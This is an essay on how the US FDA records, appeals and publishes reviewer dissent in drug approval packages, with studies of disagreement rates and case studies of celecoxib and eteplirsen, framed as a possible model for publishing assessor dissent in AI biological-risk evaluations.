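# FDA Review Memos, Recorded Reviewer Dissent and the Case for Releasing Dissent in AI Biological-Risk Assessments

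## How the FDA reviews a drug and what it must publish afterwards

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. Its physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists, toxicologists and chemists analyse the company's data and write reviews, and officials above them make the decision. If the FDA approves the drug, it posts the reviews on its website with memos and letters from the same file. This collection is called the approval package, or the "action package" in the statute. Some packages contain a recorded dissent, which is a written statement kept in the file by a reviewer or supervisor who disagrees with a conclusion or with the decision.

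Companies that build advanced AI systems now make loosely similar internal judgements about whether a model could help someone cause biological harm, and their assessors can also disagree. Whether the FDA's practice offers them a workable example depends a good deal on how that practice works, which is more complicated than the phrase "the FDA publishes its reviews" suggests.

### From submission to decision

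Two FDA centers review medicines for people. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) reviews chemical drugs and many biological medicines, such as antibodies. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) reviews vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. A company submits a new drug application for a chemical drug and a biologics license application for a biological medicine, so CDER receives both types.

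Before reviewing the science of a new drug application, the FDA has 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review, according to eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*. It may refuse an application that, for example, lacks a required section or an accurate English translation. A company that objects can ask for a conference and then insist on filing, in which case the FDA must file the application "over protest" and review it as it stands. A 180-day review period starts on the filing date, though the FDA and the company can agree to move the deadline. In practice, staff aim for the "user fee goal date", which comes from time frames the agency negotiated under the laws that make companies help pay for review.

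Each discipline, a field of review with its own staff, such as clinical medicine, biostatistics, clinical pharmacology, toxicology or product quality, then reviews its own part of the application. FDA's *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), a chapter of CDER's staff manual, sets out who does what. In each discipline, a primary reviewer analyses the data, writes a review and recommends an action. The discipline's team leader reads and signs the review. A team leader who disagrees must also write a secondary review explaining how the two recommendations differ and why. If the two cannot resolve the disagreement, the director of that discipline's division may write a short review to resolve it. All of these reviews go into the official archive.

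The cross-discipline team leader then makes sure that every discipline has filed its review and writes one covering the whole application. This person sometimes also leads one of the disciplines, most often the clinical one. In that case the cross-discipline review also serves as that discipline's secondary review, so it may be where a reader has to look for a team leader's disagreement with a primary reviewer.

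The division director in CDER's Office of New Drugs writes the next review after discussing the planned decision with the cross-discipline team leader and the reviewers. For many applications the division director is also the signatory authority, the official who makes and signs the decision. For others it is the office director, one level up. An office director who signs must write a review that gives reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the team and the division director. Before finalizing it, the office director must show it to the division director and the team leaders, and "when feasible" to the reviewers.

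The center director is not routinely involved and takes up a case only when a dispute is escalated to that level. Under CDER's rule, whoever decides the appeal should also sign the decision on the drug. At every level, one official decides, without a vote. A senior official may override the review staff, meaning decide against their recommendation, but must write down the reasons. CBER has followed the same principle. An older edition of its *Manual of Standard Operating Procedures and Policies* required a division director who did not concur with a reviewer to document the reasons in the file, and allowed the reviewer to appeal to the office director.

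While the reviews go up the chain, a regulatory project manager collects them into the action package and circulates it to the team and the signatory authority. With rare exceptions, every review must be final before the agency acts. The FDA then sends one of two main letters. An approval letter allows the company to sell the drug with the agreed labeling. In a complete response letter, the agency declines to approve the application in its present form and lists the deficiencies, along with steps that might fix them if it can suggest any. FDA's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) introduced the complete response letter to replace the "approvable" and "not approvable" letters found in older files.

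### Outside advice and early approval

For some applications, the FDA also consults an advisory committee, a group of outside experts who discuss the application in public and cast nonbinding votes on questions the agency puts to them. In U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, Congress specified that each panel must include a consumer representative, a representative of drug manufacturers with no direct stake in the matter, and at least two members with expertise in the disease concerned. Full-time federal employees who help administer the drug law cannot vote. Before approving a drug with a wholly new active component, the FDA must refer it to a committee or explain in the action letter why it did not. Within 90 days of the panel's recommendations, the responsible official must either give the affected parties a final decision or explain why there is none yet, and must document the reasoning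 behind a final decision. A committee vote offers a rare comparison when FDA staff disagree, because the panel judged the same drug without working for the people who would sign the letter.

Accelerated approval is the other procedure that recurs in contested cases. It allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early or indirect measure of benefit, such as tumour shrinkage or the level of a protein, on condition that the company runs a later trial to confirm that patients do better. Congress made failure to conduct the required study a violation of the same provision that forbids selling a drug in breach of its mandatory safety program. The FDA can also withdraw the approval. If the later trial succeeds, the company applies to convert to traditional approval, and CDER assembles another action package for that application.

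Two reviewers of such a drug can agree on what the indirect measure showed and still disagree about whether it predicts anything a patient would notice. Answering that second question requires judging biology outside the trial, and statisticians and physicians may apply different standards of proof to it.

### Equal Voice and the internal appeal

CDER's present rules for handling disagreement grew out of a question about how two of its offices should share authority over drug safety. In 2008 the Office of New Drugs, which reviews applications, and the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which watches for harm from drugs already on sale, signed an agreement that gave them an equal voice in safety decisions, according to *Drug Safety's "Equal Voice" To Be Considered At Internal CDER Workshop*, a report in the trade publication Pink Sheet. Each review division would also get a deputy director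 for safety. CDER later extended the idea to all disciplines and called the policy Equal Voice. When the guidelines came out, Pink Sheet's *CDER "Equal Voice" Policy Does Not Mean Equal Weight In Decision-Making* noted that each discipline would get equal time but not equal weight in decisions.

In the current version, FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), CDER still tells the deciding official to seek the views of every relevant discipline, but allows that official to give some more weight than others according to their relevance. The aim is "alignment", which CDER defines as "support for a decision, not necessarily the same as agreement". Someone can therefore align with an approval after recommending against it. A memo that records alignment shows that people agreed to support the decision, but not how many of them thought it was right.

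The duty to record disagreement is older and broader than Equal Voice. Under the federal rule on administrative files, which FindLaw reproduces, the file on any significant decision must contain the recommendations of individual employees and reveal "significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution". The rule applies across the agency, including CBER, whatever the outcome. CDER also tells staff to record their views and evidence in the file whether or not anyone disagreed. The deciding official must then write a memorandum explaining how the decision was reached and how it took account of differing opinions. Even a dispute between two people who are not decision-makers belongs in the file if it bears on the decision.

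However, the policy also expects those who represent a discipline to work within their management chain, so that the views they put forward match the discipline's scientific and regulatory positions. A lone statistician who disagrees with the statistics office could lose the argument there, before the wider team hears it. Anyone who cannot accept the discipline's position may still start a formal appeal.

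Staff should first try to settle the matter informally, at the lowest level they can. If that fails, there are three formal procedures, and CDER names them by letter:

- Procedure A is for a dispute inside one management chain. It goes to the official one level above the decision-maker, and can go up step by step until it reaches the center director.
- Procedure B is for a dispute between disciplines. It climbs in the same way, but at each step the deciding official has to invite the views of counterparts of equal rank in the other disciplines.
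- Procedure C goes straight to the center director and a panel convened for the purpose. CDER reserves it for urgent cases in which a staff member believes that an action, or a failure to act, will do significant damage to public health.

All three start with a signed and dated dispute statement, in which the staff member sets out the disputed position, the change wanted and the reasons. The statement must keep to the issues and avoid personal accusations, and no one may change or remove it once it is in the file. It also cannot rest on new information, which for CDER includes a fresh analysis of old data. A dissenter with such an analysis, even late in the process, must take it back to the original decision-maker. This is in line with the federal rule in FindLaw's *Internal agency review of decisions* that an internal review must rest on the administrative file, and it keeps appeals from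 turning into a second review.

CDER's ombuds, an official who handles disputes, has five business days to decide with the center director whether the stakes justify using Procedure C. The panel must be in place within another five business days and include someone from a list of names that the dissenter may supply. It has up to 35 business days to make its recommendation, and the center director then has five more to decide in writing. The whole process can take about ten weeks, which is long compared with a 180-day clock. The center director may miss a review deadline to allow for it or may shorten the panel's time.

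A dissenter can take a dispute one stage beyond the center director. FDA (2009), a staff guide that covers the whole agency, gives the dissenter ten days from the center's written opinion to submit the case to what is now the Office of Scientific Integrity. The submission has to describe the dispute and its history, assess what harm might follow if the center's view stands, and name the remedy sought. A board chaired by the agency's Chief Scientist and made up largely of ombudsmen from the centers reviews it, and the center under dispute takes no part in the deliberation. The board should finish within 60 days and the Commissioner, who heads the FDA, within 90.

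The board and the Commissioner mostly review procedure. They ask whether the center followed its own process, considered all the relevant evidence and let the dissenter be heard at every level. If it did not, the Commissioner can send the case back to the center director; otherwise the center's decision stands. The guide gives them no clear power to substitute their own reading of the trial data, although one sentence refers loosely to the Commissioner deciding "the issue under dispute". Work on the application continues during the appeal unless the center director finds that the appeal raises a significant risk to public health and that waiting would do no harm. An office director appealed through this process in 2016 over eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy.

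In its own procedure, CBER also asks staff to try to resolve disagreements informally first. Anyone directly involved can then begin a formal dispute, and the discussions and decisions are documented in the file for the submission. Both centers forbid retaliation against people who dissent. CDER's promise dates back at least to an older procedure for differing professional opinions, in which FDA declared itself "absolutely committed" to protecting employees who voice them. Still, CDER concedes in its current policy that staff "may be reluctant" to express views that differ from those of their leaders, and an appeal procedure cannot record objections that staff choose not to raise.

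Companies have a separate route for disputing a scientific finding. They can ask to meet the division director, then the office director and finally the center director, and may bring their own consultants.

### The publication law

Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and a related painkiller, valdecoxib (Bextra), left the market the following year. In *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration*, Herder, Morten and Doshi (2020) count both cases among the regulatory failures that persuaded Congress in 2007 to require the FDA to publish its approval documents.

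The provision is section 355(l)(2) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, and it covers products from both centers. The deadlines depend on what the FDA has approved:

| What the FDA must post | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Summary review | 48 hours after approval, unless it needs redaction |
| Full package for a drug with a new active moiety, or a biological product with a new active ingredient | 30 days after approval |
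| Full package for any other drug or biological product | 30 days after the third request under the Freedom of Information Act |
| Anything about an application the FDA has not approved | No duty under this provision |

The active moiety is the part of a molecule responsible for its pharmacological effect, excluding attachments such as a salt or an ester. In the 2011 edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the test for drugs was a new "active ingredient", and a parenthesis ruled out new salts and esters of old ones. Congress has therefore changed the term more than the scope since then. Under either version, a reformulation of a familiar drug falls into the third row, so the FDA can leave its reviews unposted until three people have asked for them.

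The summary review is the part of the package most relevant to dissent. It must give the conclusions of all the reviewing disciplines, flag any critical issues, and report disagreements with the company and "within the review team", along with how the FDA settled them. It must also explain any "nonconcurrence with review conclusions". Few statutes require an agency to publish its staff's disagreements, and this one requires it within two days of a drug's approval. But a director who has just decided the matter normally writes the summary, and how fully the losing side appears depends on that director. The separate reviews in the rest of the package are therefore an important check.

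CDER usually treats the division director's review as the summary review. If the division director recommended a complete response but the office director approved the drug, both reviews count as summary reviews, so the FDA publishes the overruled director's reasoning on the same fast schedule as the office director's.

In a separate provision, Congress required the package to include the decision document of the division director and the office director. A director who agrees with the summary review can say so briefly, while one who disagrees has to write a separate review or an addendum. A director can also use either form to add analysis. Outside readers tend to look for these memos first, because in them an official with the authority to decide explains a disagreement with the staff.

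A reviewer's strongest protection is the rule that a scientific review counts as the reviewer's own work and "shall not be altered by management or the reviewer once final". A reviewer who loses an argument therefore cannot go back and soften or sharpen the review. Under CDER's manual, a review is final when it is in the official archive with all the required signatures, including the team leader's. Until then, a supervisor can press for changes to the draft, and the published version will not show that this happened. The rule does not protect a dissent that the reviewer dropped before signing.

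The FDA may also redact parts of the package, and CDER's information disclosure staff decide which parts after approval. The provision does not authorize disclosure of trade secrets, confidential commercial or financial information, or other matter exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. Those exemptions extend well beyond company secrets to some personal records and some privileged internal memoranda. A company's manufacturing details are the obvious candidate for redaction. The provision does not single out scientific disagreement for removal, and removing it would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to describe disagreements in the summary review.

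The package must name each employee who "participated in the decision to approve" and who agrees to be named. The project manager asks each participant and lists those who accept. The quoted phrase does not obviously cover a dissenter who recommended rejection.

The law requires the package to include the documents that the FDA generated in reviewing the application, but it does not require anyone to write a review. Since 2019, these documents have increasingly included one joint "integrated review" instead of separate reviews from each discipline. The 2025 text of Equal Voice requires only that dissenting views go in the administrative file, although Herder and colleagues say that it requires staff to publish them. The requirement to publish comes from the statute, which applies when the FDA approves a drug.

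The 2007 provision requires the FDA to publish the action package only when it approves a drug. CDER also compiles a package, including the staff reviews, when it issues a complete response declining to approve a drug, but the provision does not require the FDA to post it. An older paragraph of the same section makes some of the company's safety and effectiveness data available on request in certain circumstances, such as when nobody is still working to get the drug approved, but it does not cover the staff reviews. If the FDA later approves a drug it had turned down, the published package must include the reviews from every round that led up to approval. A drug that is rejected and never resubmitted may leave no public record.

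## How often reviewers disagreed in 174 approvals, and what researchers learned from it

Most FDA rejections are unpublished, so anyone studying how often the agency's reviewers disagree has to start with approvals. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers the 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from January 2011 to December 2015 and listed in Drugs@FDA, its public database. A drug counted as new if it was a new molecular entity or an original biological product. About a quarter of the drugs treated cancer, and 72 were the first in their class.

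The researchers counted a disagreement wherever reviewers or officials, in the same discipline or in different ones, differed over whether to approve the drug, which patients it was for, or the conditions attached to the approval. They read the four documents in each package where staff normally report disagreements: the summary review, the office director's memo, the cross-discipline review and the medical review. They then ran keyword searches on the remaining documents. One author extracted the data and took doubtful cases to two or three colleagues.

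Forty-two packages, or 24.1%, contained at least one disagreement. Most disagreements were about the terms of approval, which staff disputed in 35 cases. Of these, 20 concerned safety warnings, required follow-up studies or the mandatory safety programs that the FDA calls risk evaluation and mitigation strategies, and 15 concerned other matters, such as the phrasing of the label. Staff disagreed about the patient population in 10 packages. Only 12 packages, or 6.9% of all the approvals, contained a disagreement about whether the FDA should approve the drug. The figures add up to more than 42 because some packages contained more than one kind of disagreement.

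The 12 drugs have little in common medically. They include ticagrelor and cangrelor for preventing blood clots, dimethyl fumarate for multiple sclerosis, pertuzumab for breast cancer, lesinurad for gout, and flibanserin for low sexual desire in women. Eteplirsen, the muscular dystrophy drug that led to a formal appeal in 2016, falls just outside the period.

MacGregor and colleagues also report 155 "instances" of disagreement, or nearly four per contested drug, but the number of separate disputes is probably lower. They list the instances by party, and the parties' totals add up to exactly 155, so a dispute between a statistician and a division director seems to count once for each of them. If so, there may have been about half as many disputes as instances.

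Only 18 of the 155 disagreements were between reviewers in the same discipline; the other 137 were between disciplines or involved the leadership. Disagreements within a discipline may often go unrecorded, because a primary reviewer and a team leader who differ can often settle the matter before either of them signs anything. In eight cases, one party came from outside the usual disciplines. For example, one reviewer filed an unsolicited review of the heart drug sacubitril-valsartan (Entresto), and the regular disciplines disagreed with its conclusions.

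### Who was against approval

For disputes over approval itself, MacGregor and colleagues recorded which party had recommended against it.

| Party | Instances over approval | Of these, party was against | Instances of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office director | 5 | 0 | 19 |
| Division director | 9 | 1 | 33 |
| Cross-discipline team leader | 8 | 4 | 23 |
| Medical reviewers | 6 | 5 | 27 |
| Statisticians | 4 | 3 | 12 |
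| Chemists | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Clinical pharmacologists | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Safety reviewers | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Nonclinical pharmacologists | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Scientific investigators and other regulatory reviewers | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pediatric and risk-management reviewers | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 41 | 16 | 155 |

Medical reviewers opposed approval in five of six instances and statisticians in three of four. Team leaders split evenly. Division directors opposed it in one of nine and office directors in none of five. In total, the disciplines opposed approval in 11 of 19 instances and directors in 1 of 14.

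The sample can't show that FDA directors are more lenient than their staff, because it includes only drugs the FDA approved. Whoever signed the approval letter was in favour by definition, and that was normally one of the directors, so the directors' score near zero is largely a result of how the sample was chosen. If a medical reviewer recommends approval, the division director refuses and signs a complete response letter, and the company then gives up, the case never enters the count. Such cases could be as common as those in which a director approved a drug over a reviewer's objection, or more common, and the table would look the same.

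Some evidence of the opposite case survives, because the package for a drug approved on a later attempt can contain a director's first refusal. The one division director who opposed approval may be an example, or an office director may have overruled them, but the table does not show which.

Leaders can also be more restrictive than reviewers without refusing a drug. According to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*, senior officials overrode career reviewers to limit the approvals of two COVID-19 vaccines, and restricted Novavax's to people aged 65 and over and others at risk of severe disease. MacGregor and colleagues' scheme would class this as a disagreement over population, but they did not record who wanted the narrower group in such disagreements.

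The 41 instances also come from only 12 drugs, so one bitterly contested approval could account for a large part of a row. The opposition column understates how many individual reviewers opposed approval, because it leaves out cases where one reviewer was against it but the discipline as a whole ended up supporting it.

The table shows that opposition to an approval mostly came from the reviewers who judge the trials, and that some of it reached the public file even though they were overruled. The subject of disagreement also varied by discipline. Of the 12 instances involving safety reviewers, one concerned approval and ten concerned the patient population or the terms. All four instances involving chemists concerned approval, presumably because a manufacturing problem can be a reason not to sell the product at all.

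Of the 12 drugs with a dispute over approval, 11 went on the market with a required follow-up study or a mandatory safety program. It is unclear whether these requirements were concessions to the dissenters, because MacGregor and colleagues do not report how many of the other 162 drugs had them, and the FDA imposes them on many drugs that nobody disputed.

### What a count of published files misses

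MacGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they could count only the disagreements staff had written down, so 24.1% may be too low. A bigger difficulty is that the amount left unwritten probably varies from office to office. Suppose staff in two review divisions argue equally often. In one, the director asks people to file their own conclusions even when they have lost the argument. In the other, staff settle their differences in meetings and then sign reviews that match. The published files would show more disagreement in the first division, even though the actual amount was the same in both.

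A low count can therefore mean that people agreed, that they resolved their disagreements well, or that they were afraid to record them. The last possibility is hard to dismiss because CDER concedes that staff may be reluctant to differ from their leaders. For the same reason, a rise in recorded dissent from one year to the next could mean that staff have become more candid, so it isn't a reliable measure of how bad the decisions were.

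The count of 42 drugs also gives a dispute over a phrase on the label the same weight as a statistician's view that the drug doesn't work. The 12 disputes over approval are the more useful figure for studying whether officials answer for overruling their staff.

The search method also has gaps. The four documents that the researchers read should report any major split. But a keyword search for disagreement might miss a case where a statistician wrote that the trials did not establish a benefit, without mentioning that a colleague thought otherwise, and the summary review also left out the disagreement. Redactions could hide other cases.

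The sample also includes no vaccines or gene therapies, so it provides no evidence about disagreements over them. A count for later years would have to use a different kind of document, because the FDA has moved to integrated reviews. MacGregor and colleagues ask whether the agency will keep publishing disagreements after this change.

### Did dissent lead to earlier precautions?

MacGregor and colleagues did not examine what happened to the disputed drugs after approval, but most of the same group did three years later. In *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023) searched the same 174 drugs for later safety actions, meaning new or stronger label warnings, public safety communications, and withdrawals for safety reasons. The FDA had taken 253 such actions, and 98 of the drugs had at least one.

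The FDA was less likely to take a later safety action on drugs with a recorded disagreement, the opposite of what one would expect if dissent were a warning sign. It did so for 16 of the 42 disputed drugs (38.1%) and 82 of the 132 others (62.1%), a relative risk of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.92). The disputed drugs were also more likely to carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, from the day of approval (47.7% against 31.1%), though the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.05).

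Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement may lead the FDA to take precautions early, so that it has less to fix later. For example, a reviewer's objection to a risk could lead to a strong warning on the label, leaving nothing new to add five years later. This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures.

The link between disagreement and boxed warnings is partly a matter of definition, because the count of disagreements includes disputes over safety warnings. Reviewers argue about whether a drug needs a boxed warning only when one is under consideration, so drugs that end up with one are more likely to be among the 42 approvals with disagreements, whether or not the dissent changed anything.

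The other explanation, which I find harder to dismiss, is that a drug's known risks may cause both the dissent and the warning. If a drug harms some patients' livers during the trials, reviewers will argue about it and the label will carry a warning. If the danger appears only after a million people have taken the drug, reviewers have nothing to argue about beforehand, and the FDA adds the warning later. This would produce both differences that Eadie and colleagues found, even if no dissenter persuaded anybody. The relative risk of 0.61 is one percentage divided by the other, so it isn't adjusted for how dangerous each drug looked at approval.

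How widely doctors prescribe a drug can also affect the number of safety actions. A drug with a boxed warning or a mandatory safety program may reach fewer patients, which gives the FDA fewer reports of harm to act on. Fewer safety actions would then not mean that each patient was safer.

Deadlines might also play a part. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier analysis by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, who found that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. If disputes slow reviews down, fewer of the disputed drugs may have been approved in those two months. This is a guess, but researchers could check it from the dates.

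The disputed drugs also differed in type from the rest. In MacGregor and colleagues' list, only seven of the 42 disputed drugs treat cancer, compared with 39 of the other 132, and the FDA may revise cancer labels at a different rate. Approval timing probably explains little of the difference in later actions. Disputed drugs would have fewer such actions if the FDA had approved them more recently, but in the same list they were approved only about two months later on average.

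Researchers could use the files to run a better test than the one Eadie and colleagues ran. For each disputed drug, they could check whether the dissenter asked for the warning that ended up on the label, and whether the rest of the team had already proposed it. Until someone does this, the evidence that dissent prevented later harm is weak. The data do count against the idea that a recorded dissent predicts later safety problems.

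### Close calls without precedent

Reviewers can also disagree with a decision the agency made a year or two earlier. Perrine Janiaud of Stanford University and colleagues studied drugs that the FDA first turned down over doubts about whether they worked and later approved. The FDA paid for most of the study, and staff from the biostatistics offices of CDER and CBER took part, according to Schneider (2021), *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA's 'close call' approvals*. The researchers started with 912 applications, according to Endpoints News' *When efficacy is borderline*. Of these, 117 had gone through more than one round of review, 22 of them mainly because of efficacy.

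Researchers compared the deficiencies in each complete response letter with the reviews and memos from the eventual approval. In 15 of the 22 cases, the company had submitted additional information, such as a new trial, corrected data or a new subgroup analysis. In the other seven, the FDA reached a different decision by reinterpreting the evidence it already had. Sometimes the decision changed after a different review division took over the drug. In eight of the 22 cases, the division director approved the drug even though some issues remained unresolved.

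When the FDA refuses approval and later grants it on the same data, that is a disagreement over time, even though everyone on the team may have agreed with each decision when it was made. A search for people who disagreed within a file, like the one MacGregor and colleagues ran, could miss such a reversal, which is another reason to treat their figure as a partial measure.

Janiaud and colleagues also found that none of the decision memos cited the reasoning behind any earlier approval. They contrasted this with the courts, where citing past rulings keeps judges' reasoning roughly consistent. In two of the 22 cases, the company pointed to the FDA's past decisions, and this contributed to approval. FDA staff told the researchers that institutional memory depends heavily on individuals and disappears when they leave. The researchers proposed a searchable database of past decisions and an expectation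 that officials cite them.

This matters because a dissent that nobody cites has little influence on the next case. A dissenting court opinion can persuade a later judge. At the FDA, a statistician's careful argument that a biomarker predicts nothing would be filed in one drug's review package, and the team reviewing the next drug with the same biomarker would have no routine way of finding it. An official can remember an earlier case without mentioning it, though, and the memos would not show that.

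The 22 cases are also unusual by design, and the researchers say they do not represent most approvals. Because every case ended in approval, the study leaves out drugs that the FDA rejected on efficacy grounds and that were never resubmitted. Close calls may become more common, since reviewers have more room to differ when there is less evidence. The share of approvals supported by two positive pivotal trials, the traditional standard, fell from 81% in 1995 to 1997 to 53% in 2015 to 2017.

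### Research since 2024

More recent research has made little use of recorded dissent. Forrest and colleagues searched for empirical studies, published between 1990 and 2025, of factors other than clinical evidence that might influence FDA approval decisions. They screened 10,226 records and kept 15 studies, which tested factors such as company size, staffing, media attention, user fees and advisory committee votes. Ten mainly measured how fast the FDA approved drugs. None tested whether disagreement among the staff affected the outcome, although Forrest and colleagues list conflict between reviewers and senior officials among the concerns that prompted their review.

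Their criteria are part of the reason. They left out studies of what happens after approval, including the work of Eadie and colleagues, and they required studies to link some factor to the approval decision, which a plain count of disagreements does not do. The question is also hard to study, because learning whether dissent changes decisions would require the cases in which the dissenter won and the FDA refused the drug, and those files are mostly not public.

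Other researchers study the criticisms in the reviews rather than who disagreed with whom. *A Framework for the Use and Likelihood of Regulatory Acceptance* deals with single-arm trials, in which every patient receives the drug and there is no comparison group. It collects FDA reviewers' objections to such trials from the clinical and statistical reviews, or from the integrated or multi-discipline reviews where separate ones were not available. Research of this kind can work well even when every reviewer agreed, because it relies on the reviewers' reasoning.

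### Celecoxib and the missing months

The best-known case of outsiders using FDA reviews is of this second kind and concerns celecoxib (Celebrex), a painkiller for arthritis. Herder and colleagues cite it as an example of how the public benefits from the documents.

Traditional anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers that bleed or perforate. Celecoxib blocks mainly one of the two enzymes that the older drugs block, and its makers hoped that it would therefore do less harm to the stomach. They tested this in the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS), published in *JAMA* in September 2000. According to the article's abstract, reproduced on the teaching page *RCT anatomy*, the study enrolled 8,059 patients, of whom 4,573 received treatment for six months. The article reported that, over six months, patients on celecoxib had fewer symptomatic ulcers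 and ulcer complications combined than patients on the older drugs.

The FDA's reviewers had the complete data, and the agency posted their reviews on its website in early 2001. *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* (Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe, 2002) describes how the reviews differed from the article. CLASS was really two trials, one comparing celecoxib with ibuprofen for up to 15 months and the other comparing it with diclofenac for up to 12 months. The article combined data from the first six months of both.

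The main outcome was different too. The protocol specified ulcer complications alone, because the FDA worried that celecoxib might interfere with ulcer healing and so lead to bleeding without warning symptoms. The protocol also allowed the company to claim an advantage only if celecoxib beat the older drugs combined and then each of them separately. When Jüni and colleagues followed these rules with the full data, the groups had similar numbers of ulcer complications. Almost all the complications in the second half of the trials occurred in patients taking celecoxib.

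The trial's investigators defended the six-month cut-off, arguing that many patients had dropped out after that point and that the groups taking the older drugs had lost more of the patients who were prone to ulcers. Jüni and colleagues replied that patients had dropped out gradually, with no jump after six months, and that withdrawal rates stayed roughly constant across the groups. The longer-term results already existed when the investigators submitted the article, but they had not told JAMA about them.

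The Therapeutics Initiative (2002), a University of British Columbia group that advises doctors, publicly changed its mind after the FDA posted the reviews. It had summarised the published result in a newsletter in February 2001, but then recalculated from the full data. Ulcer complications affected 0.50% of patients on celecoxib and 0.60% of those on the older drugs, a difference well within chance. Serious adverse events of all kinds affected 6.8% and 5.8%, respectively. This difference was also not statistically significant, but it favoured the older drugs, even though celecoxib was sold as safer.

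The group did the same for rofecoxib (Vioxx), whose large trial had appeared in another journal. The FDA's review confirmed the reduction in ulcer complications, but it also gave fuller figures on other serious harms, which were worse with rofecoxib than with the older drug naproxen. Heart attacks were nearly five times as common. The group reported this more than two years before Merck withdrew the drug.

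Others also drew on the celecoxib reviews. In a 2002 letter to the BMJ, *Celebrex's relative GI safety is overstated?*, New Zealand's drug-funding agency, PHARMAC, added the 12-to-15-month figures from the medical and statistical reviews to a published meta-analysis and got a different result. The consumer group Public Citizen used the 12-month data to look at heart risk and found more angina-related events with celecoxib (1.4% against 1.0%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

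The correction spread much more slowly than the original claim. Jüni and colleagues reported that by mid-2002 the CLASS article had sold about 30,000 reprints and been cited by 169 other articles. In December 2001 they found that most of the 58 physicians at a workshop in Berne did not know the published result was seriously biased. Sales of celecoxib rose from $2.6 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2001. Publishing the reviews made it possible to find the error, but someone still had to read hundreds of pages and then convince doctors that the error mattered.

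The outsiders in this case needed the data and the reviewers' analysis rather than a dissent, because the disagreement that mattered was between the FDA's files and a journal article. The FDA had posted the reviews before the 2007 publication law existed, as briefing papers for an advisory committee meeting on an application to supplement celecoxib's existing approval. Forrest and colleagues cite a study which found that advisory committees considered 59% of newly approved drugs in 2011 but only 6% in 2021, so for most new drugs the approval package is now the main place where outsiders can find the staff's analysis.

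## Eteplirsen, 2016: an office director contests the center director's approval

FDA staff themselves corrected the results for the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen (Exondys 51), whereas in the celecoxib case outsiders had used the agency's reviews to correct a journal article. FDA leaders then disagreed about whether the corrected results justified approval. Janet Woodcock, who directed CDER, decided in July 2016 to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, who headed the office that would normally have signed the decision, appealed it to the Commissioner. The FDA approved the drug in September and published the appeal along with the memos from both sides.

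### Twelve boys and a shortened protein

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. A mutation disrupts the gene for dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting, and the muscles gradually waste away. Boys lose physical function in childhood and adolescence and die of heart or breathing failure, usually between their teens and thirties. When the FDA was reviewing eteplirsen in 2016, it had approved no drug specifically for the disease, although doctors used steroids to delay the loss of walking.

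To make dystrophin, a cell copies the gene into RNA, joins the segments called exons and reads the result in groups of three letters. In most boys with Duchenne, a mutation shifts these groups, and the cell makes almost no dystrophin. Eteplirsen makes the cell leave out exon 51, which restores the correct grouping in about 13% of patients. The cell can then make a shortened dystrophin like that found in Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease.

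Sarepta Therapeutics, which was developing eteplirsen, first tested the drug's effect on function in 12 boys. Each week, four received 30 mg per kilogram of body weight, four received 50 mg per kilogram and four received a placebo. After 24 weeks, all 12 received the drug, and they stayed on it for more than four years. According to Unger's written appeal, *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016), the trial missed its main clinical goal, a difference in how far the boys could walk in six minutes, at both 24 and 48 weeks. With no placebo group left, Sarepta could compare the boys only with untreated patients from outside the trial. The company believed that its patients were declining more slowly, but the reviewers could not distinguish the two groups.

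Woodcock agreed that the clinical results were too weak for traditional approval. That left accelerated approval, which requires that the effect on the indirect measure be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Both sides accepted dystrophin as a suitable measure but disagreed about whether the boys had made enough of it. According to BioCentury's *How much is enough?* (2016), Commissioner Robert Califf later reduced the whole dispute to that question.

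### How much dystrophin the boys made

The first published result for eteplirsen, in a 2013 journal article, was wrong. The trial's investigators reported that the drug had raised the share of dystrophin-positive muscle fibers to 23% of normal, and Sarepta promoted the result in a press release. They had stained slices of muscle and counted every fiber that showed any dystrophin, so a fiber with a trace counted the same as a healthy one. The FDA found problems with how the company had read the slides and asked three pathologists to reread the stored images without knowing which boy or date each one came from. This time the low-dose group showed an increase, but the high-dose group and the four boys who had switched from placebo to the drug did not.

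A second method, the Western blot, measures how much dystrophin a muscle sample contains compared with healthy muscle. The FDA helped Sarepta improve its blots, and the company took new biopsies from 11 of the boys after 180 weeks. In June 2016 it also analyzed samples from 13 boys in PROMOVI, a larger trial that was still running.

| Trial and method | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
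| 12-boy trial, staining, week 180 | 1.1% of fibers positive | 17.4% of fibers positive |
| 12-boy trial, Western blot, week 180 | At most 0.37% of normal | 0.93% of normal on average |
| PROMOVI, Western blot, week 48 | 0.16% of normal on average | 0.44% of normal on average |

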